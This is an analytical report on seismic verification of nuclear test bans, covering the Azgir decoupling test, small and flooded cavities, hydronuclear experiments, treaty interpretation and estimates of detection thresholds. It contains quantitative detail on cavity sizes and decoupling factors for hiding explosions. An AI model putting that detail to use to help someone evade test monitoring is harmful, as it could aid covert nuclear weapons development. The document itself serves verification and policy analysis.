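Sterling's cavity also made secrecy harder, because creating it took an explosion 14 times as large as the one it concealed. Sykes calculated that such a cavity can fully decouple an explosion with only about one twenty-fifth of the yield that created it. Western seismologists already know where the Soviet Union set off explosions big enough to leave useful cavities, so they know which sites to watch.

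### The 1976 explosion at Azgir

The Soviet Union carried out a similar experiment at a much larger scale. On 22 December 1971 it set off a coupled explosion of 64 kt almost 1 km deep in a salt dome at Azgir, in western Kazakhstan. The explosion left a nearly spherical cavity about 74 m across. A Soviet team measured the cavity with a laser rangefinder and found no water inside. On 29 March 1976 the Soviet Union exploded a device of 8 to 10 kt in the cavity, more than 20 times the yield of Sterling.

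The simplest estimate of the decoupling factor uses the magnitudes of the two explosions, 6.06 and 4.06. The difference of two units means that the waves from the 1976 explosion were 100 times smaller. Part of that reduction came from the lower yield and has to be taken out:

- for 8 kt, 64 / 8 = 8, and 100 / 8 = 12.5;
- for 10 kt, 64 / 10 = 6.4, and 100 / 6.4 = 15.6.

The National Research Council gives the result as 12 to 15. This calculation assumes that amplitude rises in direct proportion to yield. Measurements of coupled explosions at Azgir suggest a slightly slower rise. *Underground nuclear explosions at Azgir, Kazakhstan*, a Columbia University report, gives the relation

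mb = 4.425 + 0.832 log₁₀(yield in kt).

If amplitude follows this slope, the waves from an 8 kt coupled explosion would have been only 5.6 times weaker than those from the 64 kt one, and the waves from a 10 kt explosion 4.7 times weaker. The cavity must then have reduced the amplitude by a factor of about 18 to 21. *Seismic efficiency of decoupled nuclear explosions* (Adushkin, Kitov and colleagues, 1993) also found a reduction in this range, a factor of 20, by modelling the signal 2.3 km away.

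The same paper also gives a factor of about 30, which compares yields instead of amplitudes. Adushkin and colleagues had estimated from stations up to 154 km away that the explosion's signal matched that of a coupled explosion of only about 0.25 to 0.27 kt. Dividing the true yield by that figure gives roughly 30. The Columbia relation gives a similar factor of 22 to 27, since a magnitude of 4.06 corresponds to 0.36 kt. So the published values of 12 to 15, 20 and 30 disagree less than they appear to. Sterling's 72 is a reduction in amplitude, so it should be compared with the 12 to 21 at Azgir.

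The magnitude is less certain than two decimal places suggest. Adushkin and colleagues obtained 4.35 by averaging measurements from four stations, which gives only a rough value. Using it in the simplest calculation would lower the decoupling factor to between 6 and 8. All these estimates for Azgir are well below the factor measured at Sterling.

The most likely reason is that the Azgir explosion was too large for its cavity. The method Sykes used to calculate the pressure at Sterling, applied to Azgir, gives a pressure three to nearly four times the Latter limit. The Azgir cavity could have fully decoupled explosions only up to about 2.7 kt.

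### Who recorded the Azgir explosion

Accounts conflict on whether foreign stations detected the 1976 explosion. The National Research Council states that many stations in Europe and Asia recorded it well, and that its signal was visible as far away as Canada. But Kitov wrote in 2026 that the cavity had hidden it from seismic observation outside the Soviet Union.

The station records, including those in a 1992 report that Kitov co-wrote, contradict him. Soviet stations detected the explosion up to 4,310 km away. The International Seismological Centre, which compiles readings from stations around the world, used eight stations outside the Soviet Union to locate it: four in Sweden, two in Finland, one in Norway and one in Romania. They were about 1,500 to 2,500 km from Azgir. None of the eight was in Canada, so that part of the council's account depends on the 1996 study by Sykes that it cites.

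Kitov's statement would be easier to defend if it referred to identification. The centre's bulletin listed the event as an earthquake about 350 km from Azgir, so anyone relying on the bulletin alone could have missed the test. But the National Research Council notes that news reports promptly described it as a decoupled nuclear explosion, so some analysts outside the Soviet Union had evidently recognised it.

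Detection also depended on which frequencies the instruments recorded. At several distant stations the strongest P-waves had frequencies of about 2.5 Hz, but the Soviet equipment was designed mainly for lower frequencies. Adushkin and colleagues estimated that stations using 3 to 5 Hz could detect a fully decoupled 1 kt explosion at 1,000 to 1,500 km. They thought the range might reach 2,500 km with frequencies of up to 10 to 15 Hz. Both estimates are extrapolated from a larger explosion in a region that transmits seismic waves well.

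Turnbull, who argued that decoupling is feasible well above 1 kt, claimed in 1995 that two other Soviet explosions, in mines on the Kola Peninsula in 1972 and in Ukraine in 1979, were evasive tests. The Kola explosion had a yield of 2.1 kt and a magnitude of 4.6, and 47 openly available stations recorded it, so it was clearly coupled. The Ukraine explosion had a yield of about 0.3 kt and a magnitude of 3.3. Its signal was about a third as strong as it would have been in hard rock, a difference the National Research Council attributed to the coal mine's soft rock. The NORSAR array in Norway still recorded it.

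### Why the models overestimated decoupling at Azgir

Computer models overestimated decoupling for both Sterling and Azgir. A calculation made shortly before Sterling gave a decoupling factor of about 125, compared with the measured value of 72. Modellers later adjusted their programs to reproduce Sterling and applied them to the Soviet explosion at Azgir. Two such calculations, by Glenn and Goldstein and by Murphy, gave factors of 50 to 65, several times more than the distant stations showed. Estimates from stations 2 to 110 km away are much less certain, but they too are well below the calculated values.

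The National Research Council thought the salt was the most likely reason that the 1976 test at Azgir produced a stronger signal than the models predicted. The models depend on how much stress the salt around the cavity can take before it deforms permanently. Laboratories measure this on small, intact samples, but a 64 kt explosion had already shocked the salt at Azgir. If that explosion had weakened the salt, more of the cavity wall would have deformed permanently in 1976, which would have strengthened the signal.

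A model with this kind of error could still match Sterling and be badly wrong about Azgir. At Sterling the gas pressure stayed below that of the overlying rock, so the result depended mostly on how salt springs back. At Azgir the pressure was well above that level, so the result depended much more on how salt behaves after it begins to fail.

Murphy and colleagues describe two ways of representing the salt that show how open the question was. One uses the strength of laboratory samples from the Salmon site. The other assumes that the salt is very weak at first and hardens as it deforms, which researchers introduced to reproduce the ground motion measured during Salmon. Permanent deformation reaches much farther from the explosion in the second version. Goldstein and Glenn summarized the problem as "Simulation is easy. Prediction is difficult!" in the subtitle of a 1993 paper.

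If models overstate the decoupling of explosions too large for their cavities, such explosions will be easier to detect than the models predict. The evidence for this overstatement at nuclear yields comes from a single test, but the Cowboy explosions in salt also gave lower decoupling factors than calculated.

The National Research Council scaled from the two explosions at Azgir to estimate magnitudes of 2.4 and 3.4 for fully decoupled explosions of 1 kt and 10 kt in the same salt. The Columbia report gives about 2.6 and 3.4. The estimates agree at 10 kt, close to the yield of the actual decoupling test, but differ by about 0.2 at 1 kt, where both methods extrapolate further.

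### Small cavities and flooded ones

An underground cavity does not always weaken the seismic signal. The United States tested this in Nevada with nuclear explosions in cavities much too small for full decoupling. The cavity for Mill Yard, in 1985, was a hemisphere in soft rock with a radius of 11 m, and analysts still disagree about how much it decoupled the explosion. The National Research Council estimated that fully decoupling 1 kt in the same rock would need a sphere with a radius of about 40 m, which has 96 times the volume of the Mill Yard cavity. Mill Yard also left physical evidence, because clearing the air from the tunnel afterwards released 5.9 curies of radioactive material into the atmosphere.

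A larger test, Misty Echo, used another hemispherical cavity with a radius of 11 m. Its designers wanted to find out whether a small cavity would provide at least some decoupling, since large ones are expensive to excavate. *Estimation of partial decoupling of cavity events*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories, compares Misty Echo with Mineral Quarry, a coupled explosion nearby. Measurements at the surface were inconclusive because the waves had passed through different materials on the way up, but instruments buried within 400 m of each explosion avoided that problem. The report adjusts Mineral Quarry's signal to Misty Echo's yield and finds that the cavity made the signal about twice as strong rather than weakening it.

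The Misty Echo measurement supports the calculation by Terhune and colleagues that a very small cavity can strengthen the seismic signal. Scaled to a yield of 1 kt, Misty Echo's cavity had a radius of somewhat more than 2 m, close to the 1.8 m in their calculation. The two results agree only that the signal increases, since the measured increase was larger than the calculated one and the granite in the calculation differed from the rock in Nevada.

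Water in a cavity also prevents decoupling. In 1968 a 27 kt explosion at Azgir left another large cavity, which filled with groundwater. The Soviet Union set off six nuclear devices in it between 1975 and 1979, with yields from 0.01 to 0.5 kt, mainly to produce heavy elements. Murphy and colleagues calculated that the same cavity filled with air would have fully decoupled all six, leaving their signals far too weak for distant stations to detect. With water in the cavity, the two largest, of 0.35 and 0.5 kt, registered at teleseismic distances with magnitudes between 4.0 and 4.5, roughly what a coupled 1 kt explosion would produce in the same salt.

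Water transmits the shock to the cavity wall with far less loss than air does. The explosion also turns some of the water into a bubble of steam, which expands and collapses. In the smallest explosion, of 10 tons, this motion produced a distinct peak in the signal at around 10 Hz, where the waves were at least five times stronger than at low frequencies. A flooded cavity is therefore more likely to draw attention to a test than to hide it.

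### The 2026 experiment in Nevada

On 30 September 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, set off a chemical explosion in P Tunnel at its Nevada test site. According to NNSA (2026), the experiment was especially intended to improve detection of decoupled explosions, the type of test that the US government accuses China of carrying out in 2020. Researchers will use the data to check physical models and refine the algorithms that analyse possible nuclear tests.

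The researchers measured ground motion with seismometers and accelerometers. They also used infrasound and electromagnetic sensors, weather instruments, and samplers for chemicals and radiotracers, which are radioactive substances released deliberately to track where gas or particles go. Together, these instruments could show how a single explosion appears to different kinds of sensor, and whether gas escapes when the seismic signal is weak. Most earlier decoupling experiments provided only seismic data.

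NNSA called the experiment a success on the day it took place, but its announcement gave no measurements, charge size or cavity dimensions, so outside researchers cannot yet derive a decoupling factor or compare the explosion with the Kirghizian series. They would also have to convert any result from chemical to nuclear explosives. In the model of the Kirghizian limestone, that conversion accounts for the difference between a decoupling factor of 25 and one of 50 to 60.

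## Tests too small to detect without any cavity

Some nuclear explosions are too weak for distant stations to detect even when they are set off in close contact with the rock. In the smallest, the nuclear reaction releases no more energy than the chemical explosive that starts it. How much this gap in monitoring matters depends on what a state could learn from such tests. Governments have disagreed about whether everyone accepts that the treaty forbids them.

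### Subcritical and hydronuclear experiments

In a fission weapon, chemical explosive compresses plutonium or uranium until it sustains a chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. In a subcritical experiment, scientists compress the same materials, but the chain reaction dies out. The treaty allows these experiments, and the United States and Russia carry them out underground at their old test sites.

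In a hydronuclear test the chain reaction sustains itself but releases very little energy. One definition limits this energy to that of the chemical explosive driving the experiment. Governments have also used fixed limits. The maximum was about 2 kg of TNT equivalent in American usage and 100 kg in Russian usage, so an experiment with a 50 kg yield would be hydronuclear only under the Russian limit.

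Both limits are tiny by the standards of nuclear weapons. The National Research Council calculated that a yield equivalent to 2 kg of TNT comes from splitting 0.12 milligrams of uranium or plutonium. The Nagasaki bomb split 1.2 kg, ten million times as much.

### The American and Soviet record

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in 1958 while they negotiated a ban. After the moratorium began, American scientists found that some weapons already in production might not be "one-point safe". A weapon is one-point safe if an accident that sets off its chemical explosive at a single point causes no significant nuclear explosion. The moratorium ruled out ordinary nuclear tests, so the laboratories used hydronuclear tests instead. Los Alamos carried out 35, and Livermore carried out 11 at the Nevada test site.

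The rules for these 46 tests limited the nuclear energy to one pound of TNT equivalent, and the largest release was below a hundredth of a pound, or about 5 grams. Because of that limit, President Eisenhower decided that the tests did not count as nuclear weapon tests. Officials also considered using such experiments to develop weapons, but the moratorium ended in 1961 and they never pursued the idea.

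The Soviet programme was larger and had broader aims. Russian experts have reported about 90 hydronuclear experiments up to 1990, and a published catalogue lists 85 of them at Semipalatinsk. Some concerned safety, some produced radiation to study its effects, and others measured how plutonium and uranium behave under extreme pressure and temperature. Soviet physicists carried out about 40 of this last kind between 1958 and 1963. The National Research Council concluded that such work was apparently much more closely tied to weapons development in the Soviet Union than in the United States.

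Viktor Mikhailov, a former Russian minister of atomic energy, also classed tests with yields below a ton as laboratory experiments and left them out of the catalogue of Soviet nuclear tests. It is unclear whether Russia has continued such experiments since 1990. A Chinese weapons official told two members of the American committee that China does not conduct them.

### How the ban came to mean zero yield

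The treaty's first article, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The treaty sets no minimum yield and does not define a nuclear explosion in technical terms.

Negotiators left the exact boundary between banned and permitted activities to the record of their talks and to mutual understanding, so governments can consider borderline activities case by case. According to the US State Department's analysis of the treaty, Article I forbids explosions but not every release of nuclear energy. Its list of legal activities includes nuclear reactors, laboratory fusion experiments and subcritical experiments. A simple energy limit would have been hard to reconcile with that list, because reactors and fusion experiments also release nuclear energy.

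The nuclear powers did not all want a complete ban at first, and they spent years discussing low levels of testing that the treaty might permit. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reports that Britain and France withdrew a proposal on safety tests in 1995, and that the United States and France committed themselves to zero yield. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (2025) describes the American decision to insist on banning even hydronuclear tests as a key breakthrough. In March 1996 China's chief negotiator, Sha Zukang, said the treaty would ban explosions "without any threshold".

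Under this understanding, a test is illegal if it produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. Subcritical experiments are therefore legal, but a hydronuclear test is illegal even if it releases only as much energy as a few grams of TNT.

Critics of the treaty have long doubted that Russia accepts this line. In 2009 the Republican appointees to a congressional commission on nuclear strategy argued that the treaty had no agreed definition of the tests it bans and that Russia was not complying with the treaty. The full bipartisan commission agreed only that the United States should seek clarification of which tests are banned. The National Research Council noted some dispute about whether Russia considers hydronuclear tests of up to 100 kg legal.

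Russia's public statements, however, support a ban on tests of any yield. *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing* (Kimball, 2019) collects many of them. Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the treaty, but the statements are on the record. Stephen Ledogar, the chief American negotiator, testified under oath in 1999 that Russia and the other nuclear powers had agreed to ban hydronuclear experiments. Russian officials took the same position when their parliament considered ratification in 2000. In 2017 a deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, co-wrote an article stating that the ban applies "whatever the yield".

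The statements that mention hydronuclear experiments by name are the strongest evidence, because a general promise not to carry out nuclear explosions would leave a loophole for a government that, like Eisenhower's or Mikhailov's, did not count such experiments as tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *CTBT ratification and fact-twisting arguments* also cites Russian statements to reject the claim that Russia follows a looser standard. These statements are good evidence of what Russia agreed to, but they cannot show what happens underground at its test site.

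### Why distant sensors cannot settle the question

The National Research Council judged hydronuclear tests "essentially impossible to detect" by any known remote technique. A strong steel vessel can contain the whole experiment, leaving nothing for remote monitors to detect. The committee thought such a test might be hard to detect, or to distinguish from a subcritical one, even with persistent monitoring close to the experiment.

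Without a vessel, the signal would still be very weak. If the usual relation between yield and magnitude held at such small sizes, a coupled explosion of 100 kg would have a magnitude of about 0.45. Its waves would be roughly 900 times smaller than those of a magnitude 3.4 event, the lower of the IMS thresholds for 2007. A nearby seismometer might record the explosion, but analysts could not distinguish it from the chemical explosion in a subcritical experiment using the recording alone.

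Monitoring improves quickly as the yield rises from a ton to hundreds of tons, though much depends on the location. In *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, Liang (2026) cites a finding by Péczeli and Goodwin of Livermore's Center for Global Security Research that comparison with recordings of past explosions may reveal new ones of a few tons or less at known test sites. The Russian site on Novaya Zemlya is especially well covered.

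In 1999 American newspapers reported that Russia might have carried out small nuclear explosions there on 8 and 23 September. In *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate*, Sykes (2000) checked the second date against Norwegian monitoring data. The stations detected no event, and their threshold that day was magnitude 1.84. Sykes concluded that any coupled explosion must have been smaller than about one ton. The National Research Council's later relation between magnitude and yield would put the limit nearer 2.5 tons. Sykes thought a yield above about 15 tons was unlikely even if the explosion took place in a large, deep cavity in hard rock. The data therefore excluded an ordinary nuclear test but not a hydronuclear one.

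Satellites can show activity at a test site, but subcritical experiments use much of the same equipment as past nuclear tests. This similarity contributed to a false alarm in 1997. According to Sykes, Russia carried out a subcritical experiment at Novaya Zemlya on 14 August, and the United States observed it. Two days later, a small earthquake occurred under the nearby Kara Sea. The first American estimate of its location used data from only two stations, and someone entered the coordinates of an old nuclear test. On 18 August, the CIA issued an alert that Russia had probably tested a weapon.

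Within weeks, seismologists in four countries had identified the event as an earthquake. In November, the CIA accepted that the event was not nuclear and almost certainly had nothing to do with the test site, but still said that experts could not tell whether it was an earthquake or an explosion.

### What small tests are worth

In 2012, the National Research Council compared what states could achieve by testing at different yields with how likely they were to be caught. The table summarises its assessment. A state testing at a higher yield could also gain the benefits listed for lower ones.

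| Yield | Chance of detection | States with little testing experience | States with much testing experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 ton | likely to remain undetected | general experience with weapons physics | safety checks, confirmation of some simple designs, some stockpile questions |
| 1 to 100 tons | may escape detection, depending strongly on location | safety checks, work on simple designs | low-yield weapons of simple design |
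| 100 tons to 1 kt | likely to be detected unless the tester takes evasive measures | improved designs | checks on existing weapons and some untested designs |
| 1 to 10 kt | unlikely to be concealable | first steps towards more advanced weapons | some new advanced weapons |
| above 10 kt | not concealable | eventual development of advanced weapons | new strategic weapons |

The committee concluded that the most valuable tests are also the easiest to detect. Russia and China would probably need several tests of more than a kiloton to deploy strategic weapons unlike any they had already tested. Less experienced states would need tests of that size to have confidence in a modern thermonuclear weapon. But a simple fission bomb may need no test, so a test ban cannot prevent a state from building one.

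The committee could not identify any significant advantage for a state in conducting tests below a ton. It also found that hydronuclear tests could be of some benefit to Russia in maintaining or modernising its arsenal. The two findings are compatible only if upkeep and modest improvements do not count as a significant advantage. A series of hydronuclear tests would use up scarce plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a country just starting a weapons programme.

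American weapons scientists have shown little interest in such tests. In 2009 laboratory leaders told the committee that, even if hydronuclear tests were allowed, they would rather spend the money on computer modelling and other experiments. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, had reached a similar view in 1995. Keeping the yield so low requires drastic changes to the device, and JASON was not persuaded that the results would reveal small changes in the performance of existing weapons.

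Past testing also suggests that low yields were a low priority. Sykes cites a count of American tests from 1980 to 1984 in which only about 5 percent were below a kiloton, and most of those studied the effects of explosions. The largest group was between 7 and 20 kt. But the laboratories could choose larger tests at the time, so the count does not show how much they would have valued small ones if those had been the only kind they could conceal. Soviet scientists evidently found some use for hydronuclear experiments, since the Soviet Union carried them out while it was also free to conduct full-scale tests.

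Opponents of the treaty worry more about the gap between a state that cheats and one that does not. Paul Robinson, then director of Sandia National Laboratories, told the Senate in 1999 that the United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if it kept to zero yield while others tested up to the limit of detection. The Republican commissioners of 2009 feared that American understanding would fall further behind and that the country would become less able to deter tactical nuclear threats against its allies. The physicist Richard Garwin disagreed, testifying that scientists had thoroughly explored the usefulness of undetected tests and found it minimal.

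The Senate rejected the treaty that October, with 48 votes in favour, 51 against and 67 needed (Péczeli and Goodwin, 2020, *Technical Issues in the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Ratification Debate*).

The National Research Council and Robinson disagree partly because they asked different questions. The Council asked whether secret tests could create a threat that would force the United States to resume testing, and found no such threat. Robinson asked whether a cheating state would gain knowledge that a law-abiding state would miss. A cheating state could gain some knowledge without creating that kind of threat.

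Robinson's warning also covered all tests up to the detection limit. It is more convincing for tests of tens or hundreds of tons than for tests of a few kilograms, because an experienced state could use the larger tests to develop low-yield battlefield weapons. But the committee judged that Russia could almost certainly field new ones from past designs without testing. Secret tests might make such weapons more reliable or better suited to their purpose, which is a smaller gain than the ability to build them. The evidence that hydronuclear tests alone would give a decisive advantage is weak.

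### The accusations since 2019

In December 2015 a senior State Department official, Rose Gottemoeller, told Congress that North Korea was the only state to have conducted a test with a nuclear yield this century. The official American position changed in 2019. On 29 May Robert Ashley, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Russia was "probably" not keeping to the zero-yield standard. A reporter asked whether Russia was conducting tests with a nuclear yield or had only set up its site so that it could. Ashley replied that Russia had the capability.

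On 13 June the agency went further and said the US government had assessed that Russia had conducted tests with a nuclear yield. It gave no dates, yields, evidence or confidence level. Kimball suggested that new officials might have reinterpreted old intelligence. No public information confirms or rules out that explanation.

Russia denied the accusation. The foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called it "a crude provocation", and Ryabkov said Russia was fully complying with the treaty and its own moratorium. Ashley had also said that Russia had not affirmed zero yield, but admitted he did not know about Ryabkov's 2017 article. Later that June, according to the CTBTO (2019), a group of senior figures who support the treaty reaffirmed that all signatories share the zero-yield understanding.

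The American charges against China were more cautious at first. Ashley said that China's secrecy raised questions about its compliance. In August 2019 the State Department reported that China had probably carried out several "nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" in 2018, a phrase that could include legal subcritical experiments. The department did not conclude that China had broken its commitments.

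By December 2025 the White House had produced no new evidence for President Trump's claim that Russia and China were testing, according to the Arms Control Association. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an undersecretary of state, made the first direct official accusation against China, alleging that it had conducted nuclear explosive tests and had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He named one date, in June 2020. China called the accusation "completely groundless" and, Liang reported, a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

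The charges against Russia and China require different evidence. A hydronuclear test at Novaya Zemlya might leave no signal outside its containment vessel, so the lack of a seismic record does not clear Russia. An explosion of hundreds of tons would probably be detectable unless China had decoupled it, as DiNanno alleged, and even then it might leave a weak seismic signal that outsiders could examine.

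Instruments close to the experiments could help resolve the dispute over hydronuclear tests. The Arms Control Association has proposed placing standard neutron detectors at the Russian, American and Chinese test sites to show whether an experiment produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. American laboratories have studied ways to do this in Nevada. The Association is more optimistic about local monitoring than the National Research Council, but its proposal assumes that the host country will cooperate. In 2002, a Russian presidential adviser suggested extra sensors and data exchanges at test sites, though Russia expected such steps to follow American ratification of the treaty.

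Cooperation of this kind now looks difficult with Russia. *В США провели испытание по обнаружению ядерных взрывов* (Aleshin, 2026) reported on 1 October that the Russian foreign ministry had called American preparations for testing a direct threat to the moratorium and had promised to respond if the United States tested. Progress may be easier with China. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns about a new arms race* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported five days later that the Trump administration was seeking reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. Such visits would help settle the testing dispute only if they included the test sites and allowed measurements during experiments.

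## How estimates of the smallest detectable test changed

In 1958 scientists meeting in Geneva thought that a worldwide network could monitor underground explosions down to about 5 kt. By 2012 the National Research Council put the limit for regions with good networks at about 20 tons, 250 times lower. But in February 2026 Floyd gave the limit of the IMS as 500 tons. Most of the apparent disagreement arises because the estimates differ in whether they apply to the whole world or one region, whether they concern detection or identification, and whether they allow for decoupling. The table compares the main estimates, including those in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988).

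| Estimate | Network | Standard | Coupled explosion | With decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva experts, 1958 | about 170 land stations and 10 ships, planned only | identification, with inspections of doubtful events | 5 kt | not considered |
| American revision, 1959 | the same | the same | about 20 kt | far higher in theory |
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1988 | possible stations outside and inside the Soviet Union | identification with high confidence | about 1 kt, from outside | around 5 kt, with stations inside |
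| National Academy of Sciences, 2002 | completed IMS primary network | detection at three or more stations | 30 to 60 tons in most of Europe, Asia and North Africa | 1 to 2 kt, considering all obstacles |
| National Research Council, 2012 | IMS primary stations, or regional networks | 90 percent chance of detection | 220 to 560 tons worldwide, about 20 tons with regional networks | below 1 kt in well-covered regions, for at most a 10 percent chance of detection |
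| Floyd, 2026 | IMS | detection, no probability given | 500 tons, coupling not stated | not stated |

Estimates of the smallest detectable coupled explosion fell by a factor of a hundred or more. Estimates that allow for decoupling fell only from around 5 kt to around 1 kt after 1988, and part of that drop reflects a change in the question.

### From Geneva to the treaty of 1963

In the summer of 1958, scientists from Western and Communist countries met at the Conference of Experts and designed a network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships. They expected it to identify most earthquakes with signals as strong as that of a 5 kt underground explosion. Inspectors would visit the sites of events that remained unidentified. The experts had little data, because Rainier, a 1.7 kt test in Nevada, was the only contained underground nuclear explosion with good seismic records.

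The experts' main method of telling explosions from earthquakes used the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the ground should first move upward at every station, whereas an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. The method works only if the very start of the signal can be distinguished from the noise. In October 1958 the United States set off more underground explosions in Nevada, and their first movements were harder to read than the experts had assumed. The signals were also weaker than expected from the Rainier test, so an explosion of a given yield had to be distinguished from smaller earthquakes, which are more numerous. American advisers concluded in early 1959 that the planned network could do at 20 kt roughly what the experts had promised at 5 kt, but Soviet scientists disputed this.

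The United States raised decoupling at the negotiations in the same year. It increased the estimates more than the new test data did, because it multiplied whatever limit the seismologists agreed on. At the theoretical factor of 700 then under discussion, a limit of 5 kt would become 3,500 kt for a decoupled test.

In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests only above seismic magnitude 4.75, which American officials equated with about 20 kt. The talks then stalled over inspections. By early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The treaty signed that August avoided the problem by leaving underground tests legal and banning only those in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Decoupling contributed to this outcome by weakening the case that instruments could replace inspectors,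 but the Soviet government also regarded inspectors as potential spies.

According to the National Academy of Sciences, the 1963 treaty had no international monitoring system and relied on the nuclear powers to watch each other. The next limit on underground testing, agreed in 1974, was 150 kt. Distant stations could easily detect explosions of that size, so the dispute moved from detection to the accuracy of yield estimates.

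### The case for stations inside the Soviet Union

The American seismologists Evernden, Archambeau and Cranswick argued in *An Evaluation of Seismic Decoupling and Underground Nuclear Test Monitoring Using High-Frequency Seismic Data* (1986) that monitors could identify much smaller explosions than most specialists believed. They proposed using the high-frequency waves that a cavity weakens least, which would require stations inside the country being monitored.

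Some evidence came almost immediately from a few seismic stations around the Semipalatinsk test site, placed there under an agreement between the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences. One station clearly recorded a 10-ton chemical explosion 255 km away, even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand arrived at about the same time. The Office of Technology Assessment reported general agreement that high frequencies gave useful data. Seismologists still disagreed about how far results from one part of Kazakhstan, or from the United States, would apply to the rest of the Soviet Union.

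Its own assessment was that, if nobody tried to hide an explosion, stations outside the Soviet Union could detect yields below 1 kt anywhere in the country and identify them down to about 1 kt. If the tester used a cavity, detection and identification became harder by an amount that depended on the yield.

The office saw no credible way to evade an external network above 10 kt. Between 10 kt and 1 or 2 kt, it thought a sufficiently large cavity in salt was feasible with enough effort. Monitors would then need stations throughout the Soviet Union, especially near salt deposits, and treaty rules on large chemical explosions. With these measures, most experts thought they could monitor a limit of around 5 kt, though individual opinions ranged from 1 to 10 kt. Below 1 or 2 kt, cavities in granite and other rocks also became possible. A dense internal network might detect such explosions, but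 the office found no convincing evidence that anyone could distinguish them from the many small earthquakes and industrial blasts.

Identification was therefore the main obstacle in 1988, and later experience has favoured the argument Evernden and his colleagues made about it. The National Research Council reported in 2012 that monitors could use high-frequency regional waves to identify explosions as small as a few tons over broad regions. This does not confirm every threshold Evernden's group proposed, because performance still depends on how close the stations are and how well the local rock transmits the waves.

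### The Academies' estimates of 2002 and 2012

By 2002, the National Academy of Sciences had an actual network to assess. The network's planners had informally aimed to detect explosions of about 1 kt, and most of their experience came from distant stations. The Academy calculated that at least three stations in the completed primary network would detect a coupled explosion of only 30 to 60 tons in hard rock in most of Europe, Asia and North Africa.

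Ten years later the National Research Council gave 90 tons for roughly the same area, in rock that transmits seismic waves well. The estimate was higher partly because the earlier one assumed 50 finished stations and the later one described the 38 that were sending data in late 2007, not because the network had become less sensitive. Finishing the network would lower the threshold in Asia by 0.1 to 0.2 magnitude units, from 90 tons to between about 56 and 71 tons. The remaining difference comes largely from how magnitude is converted to yield. The 2002 figures were a compromise between two conversion relations, one of which gives 25 tons at magnitude 3.25 and the other 71 tons.

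The National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that nobody could reliably hide a decoupled explosion larger than 1 or 2 kt. Multiplying its detection threshold of 100 tons by a decoupling factor of 70 gives 7 kt, but the committee rejected that limit as implausible because a tester would have to overcome many other obstacles at the same time, from excavating in secret to containing radioactive gas. It also dismissed claims that cavities could hide 20 or even 50 kt. At a factor of 70, those explosions would look like coupled ones of about 290 and 710 tons, well above the detection threshold.

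In 2012 the National Research Council found that a tester in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to stay below 1 kt, even with full decoupling, to keep the chance of detection to 10 percent or less, a margin that a careful tester would want. This is not a straightforward improvement on the 2002 report's 1 or 2 kt, because that report attached no such percentage to its estimate and the 2012 finding also counts stations outside the IMS. For the world as a whole, the same committee still considered evasion credible up to "a few kilotons", which is no lower than the 2002 estimate. For well-monitored places, its figure was a few hundred tons.

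The clearest progress between the two reports was regional. The National Research Council noted that knowledge of decoupling had barely changed in those ten years, while detection had improved significantly. The detection limit fell because monitoring networks improved, and there was no new evidence that cavities work less well than previously thought.

### Turning a threshold into a decoupled yield

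The committee's calculation is simple enough to repeat. It starts with the magnitude that a network has a 90 percent chance of detecting and finds the coupled yield from the relation for small explosions in rock that transmits waves well:

log₁₀(yield in kt) = mb − 4.45.

It then multiplies that yield by a decoupling factor, 70 for salt or 20 to 40 for hard rock. Two of its cases show how much depends on the network:

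- Regional networks have a threshold of magnitude 2.8. The logarithm is −1.65, so the coupled yield is 0.022 kt, or about 22 tons. Multiplying by 70 gives 1.6 kt, and multiplying by 20 and 40 gives 0.4 and 0.9 kt.
- The IMS primary stations have a threshold of magnitude 3.4 across the northern continents. The logarithm is −1.05, so the coupled yield is 0.089 kt, or about 89 tons. Multiplying by 70 gives 6.2 kt, and multiplying by 20 and 40 gives 1.8 and 3.6 kt.

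The finding of less than 1 kt comes from a third case, in which regional networks have about a 10 percent chance of detecting a magnitude 2.2 event. That magnitude corresponds to a coupled explosion of about 6 tons, or only 0.4 kt even with a decoupling factor of 70. The finding would not hold without the regional networks, because the IMS primary stations have the same chance of detection at magnitude 3.0, which corresponds to a decoupled yield of 2.5 kt in salt.

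In rock that transmits seismic waves poorly, the yield for any given magnitude is 2.5 times larger, so magnitude 2.8 corresponds to a coupled test of 56 tons. In one of its notes, the committee allows for a factor of about four, which fits the older relation for larger tests better than the relation it used here.

The National Research Council included these figures to compare networks and warned against reading them as "practical realities or bottom-line capabilities". The multiplication assumes full decoupling at every yield, although the Azgir test achieved a decoupling factor well below 70 and no decoupled nuclear test in hard rock is known. The salt figures also assume a suitable cavity, and the committee thought intelligence agencies would probably notice an attempt to make one in the few places with the right kind of salt.

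The highest yield in the committee's calculations, 16 kt, would require a cavity far larger than could be built. It comes from applying a decoupling factor of 70 to the detection threshold for the least well-covered parts of the world, magnitude 3.8. Scaling up from a radius of 25 m for 1 kt, the cavity would need a volume of about a million cubic metres, roughly five times that of the Azgir cavity.

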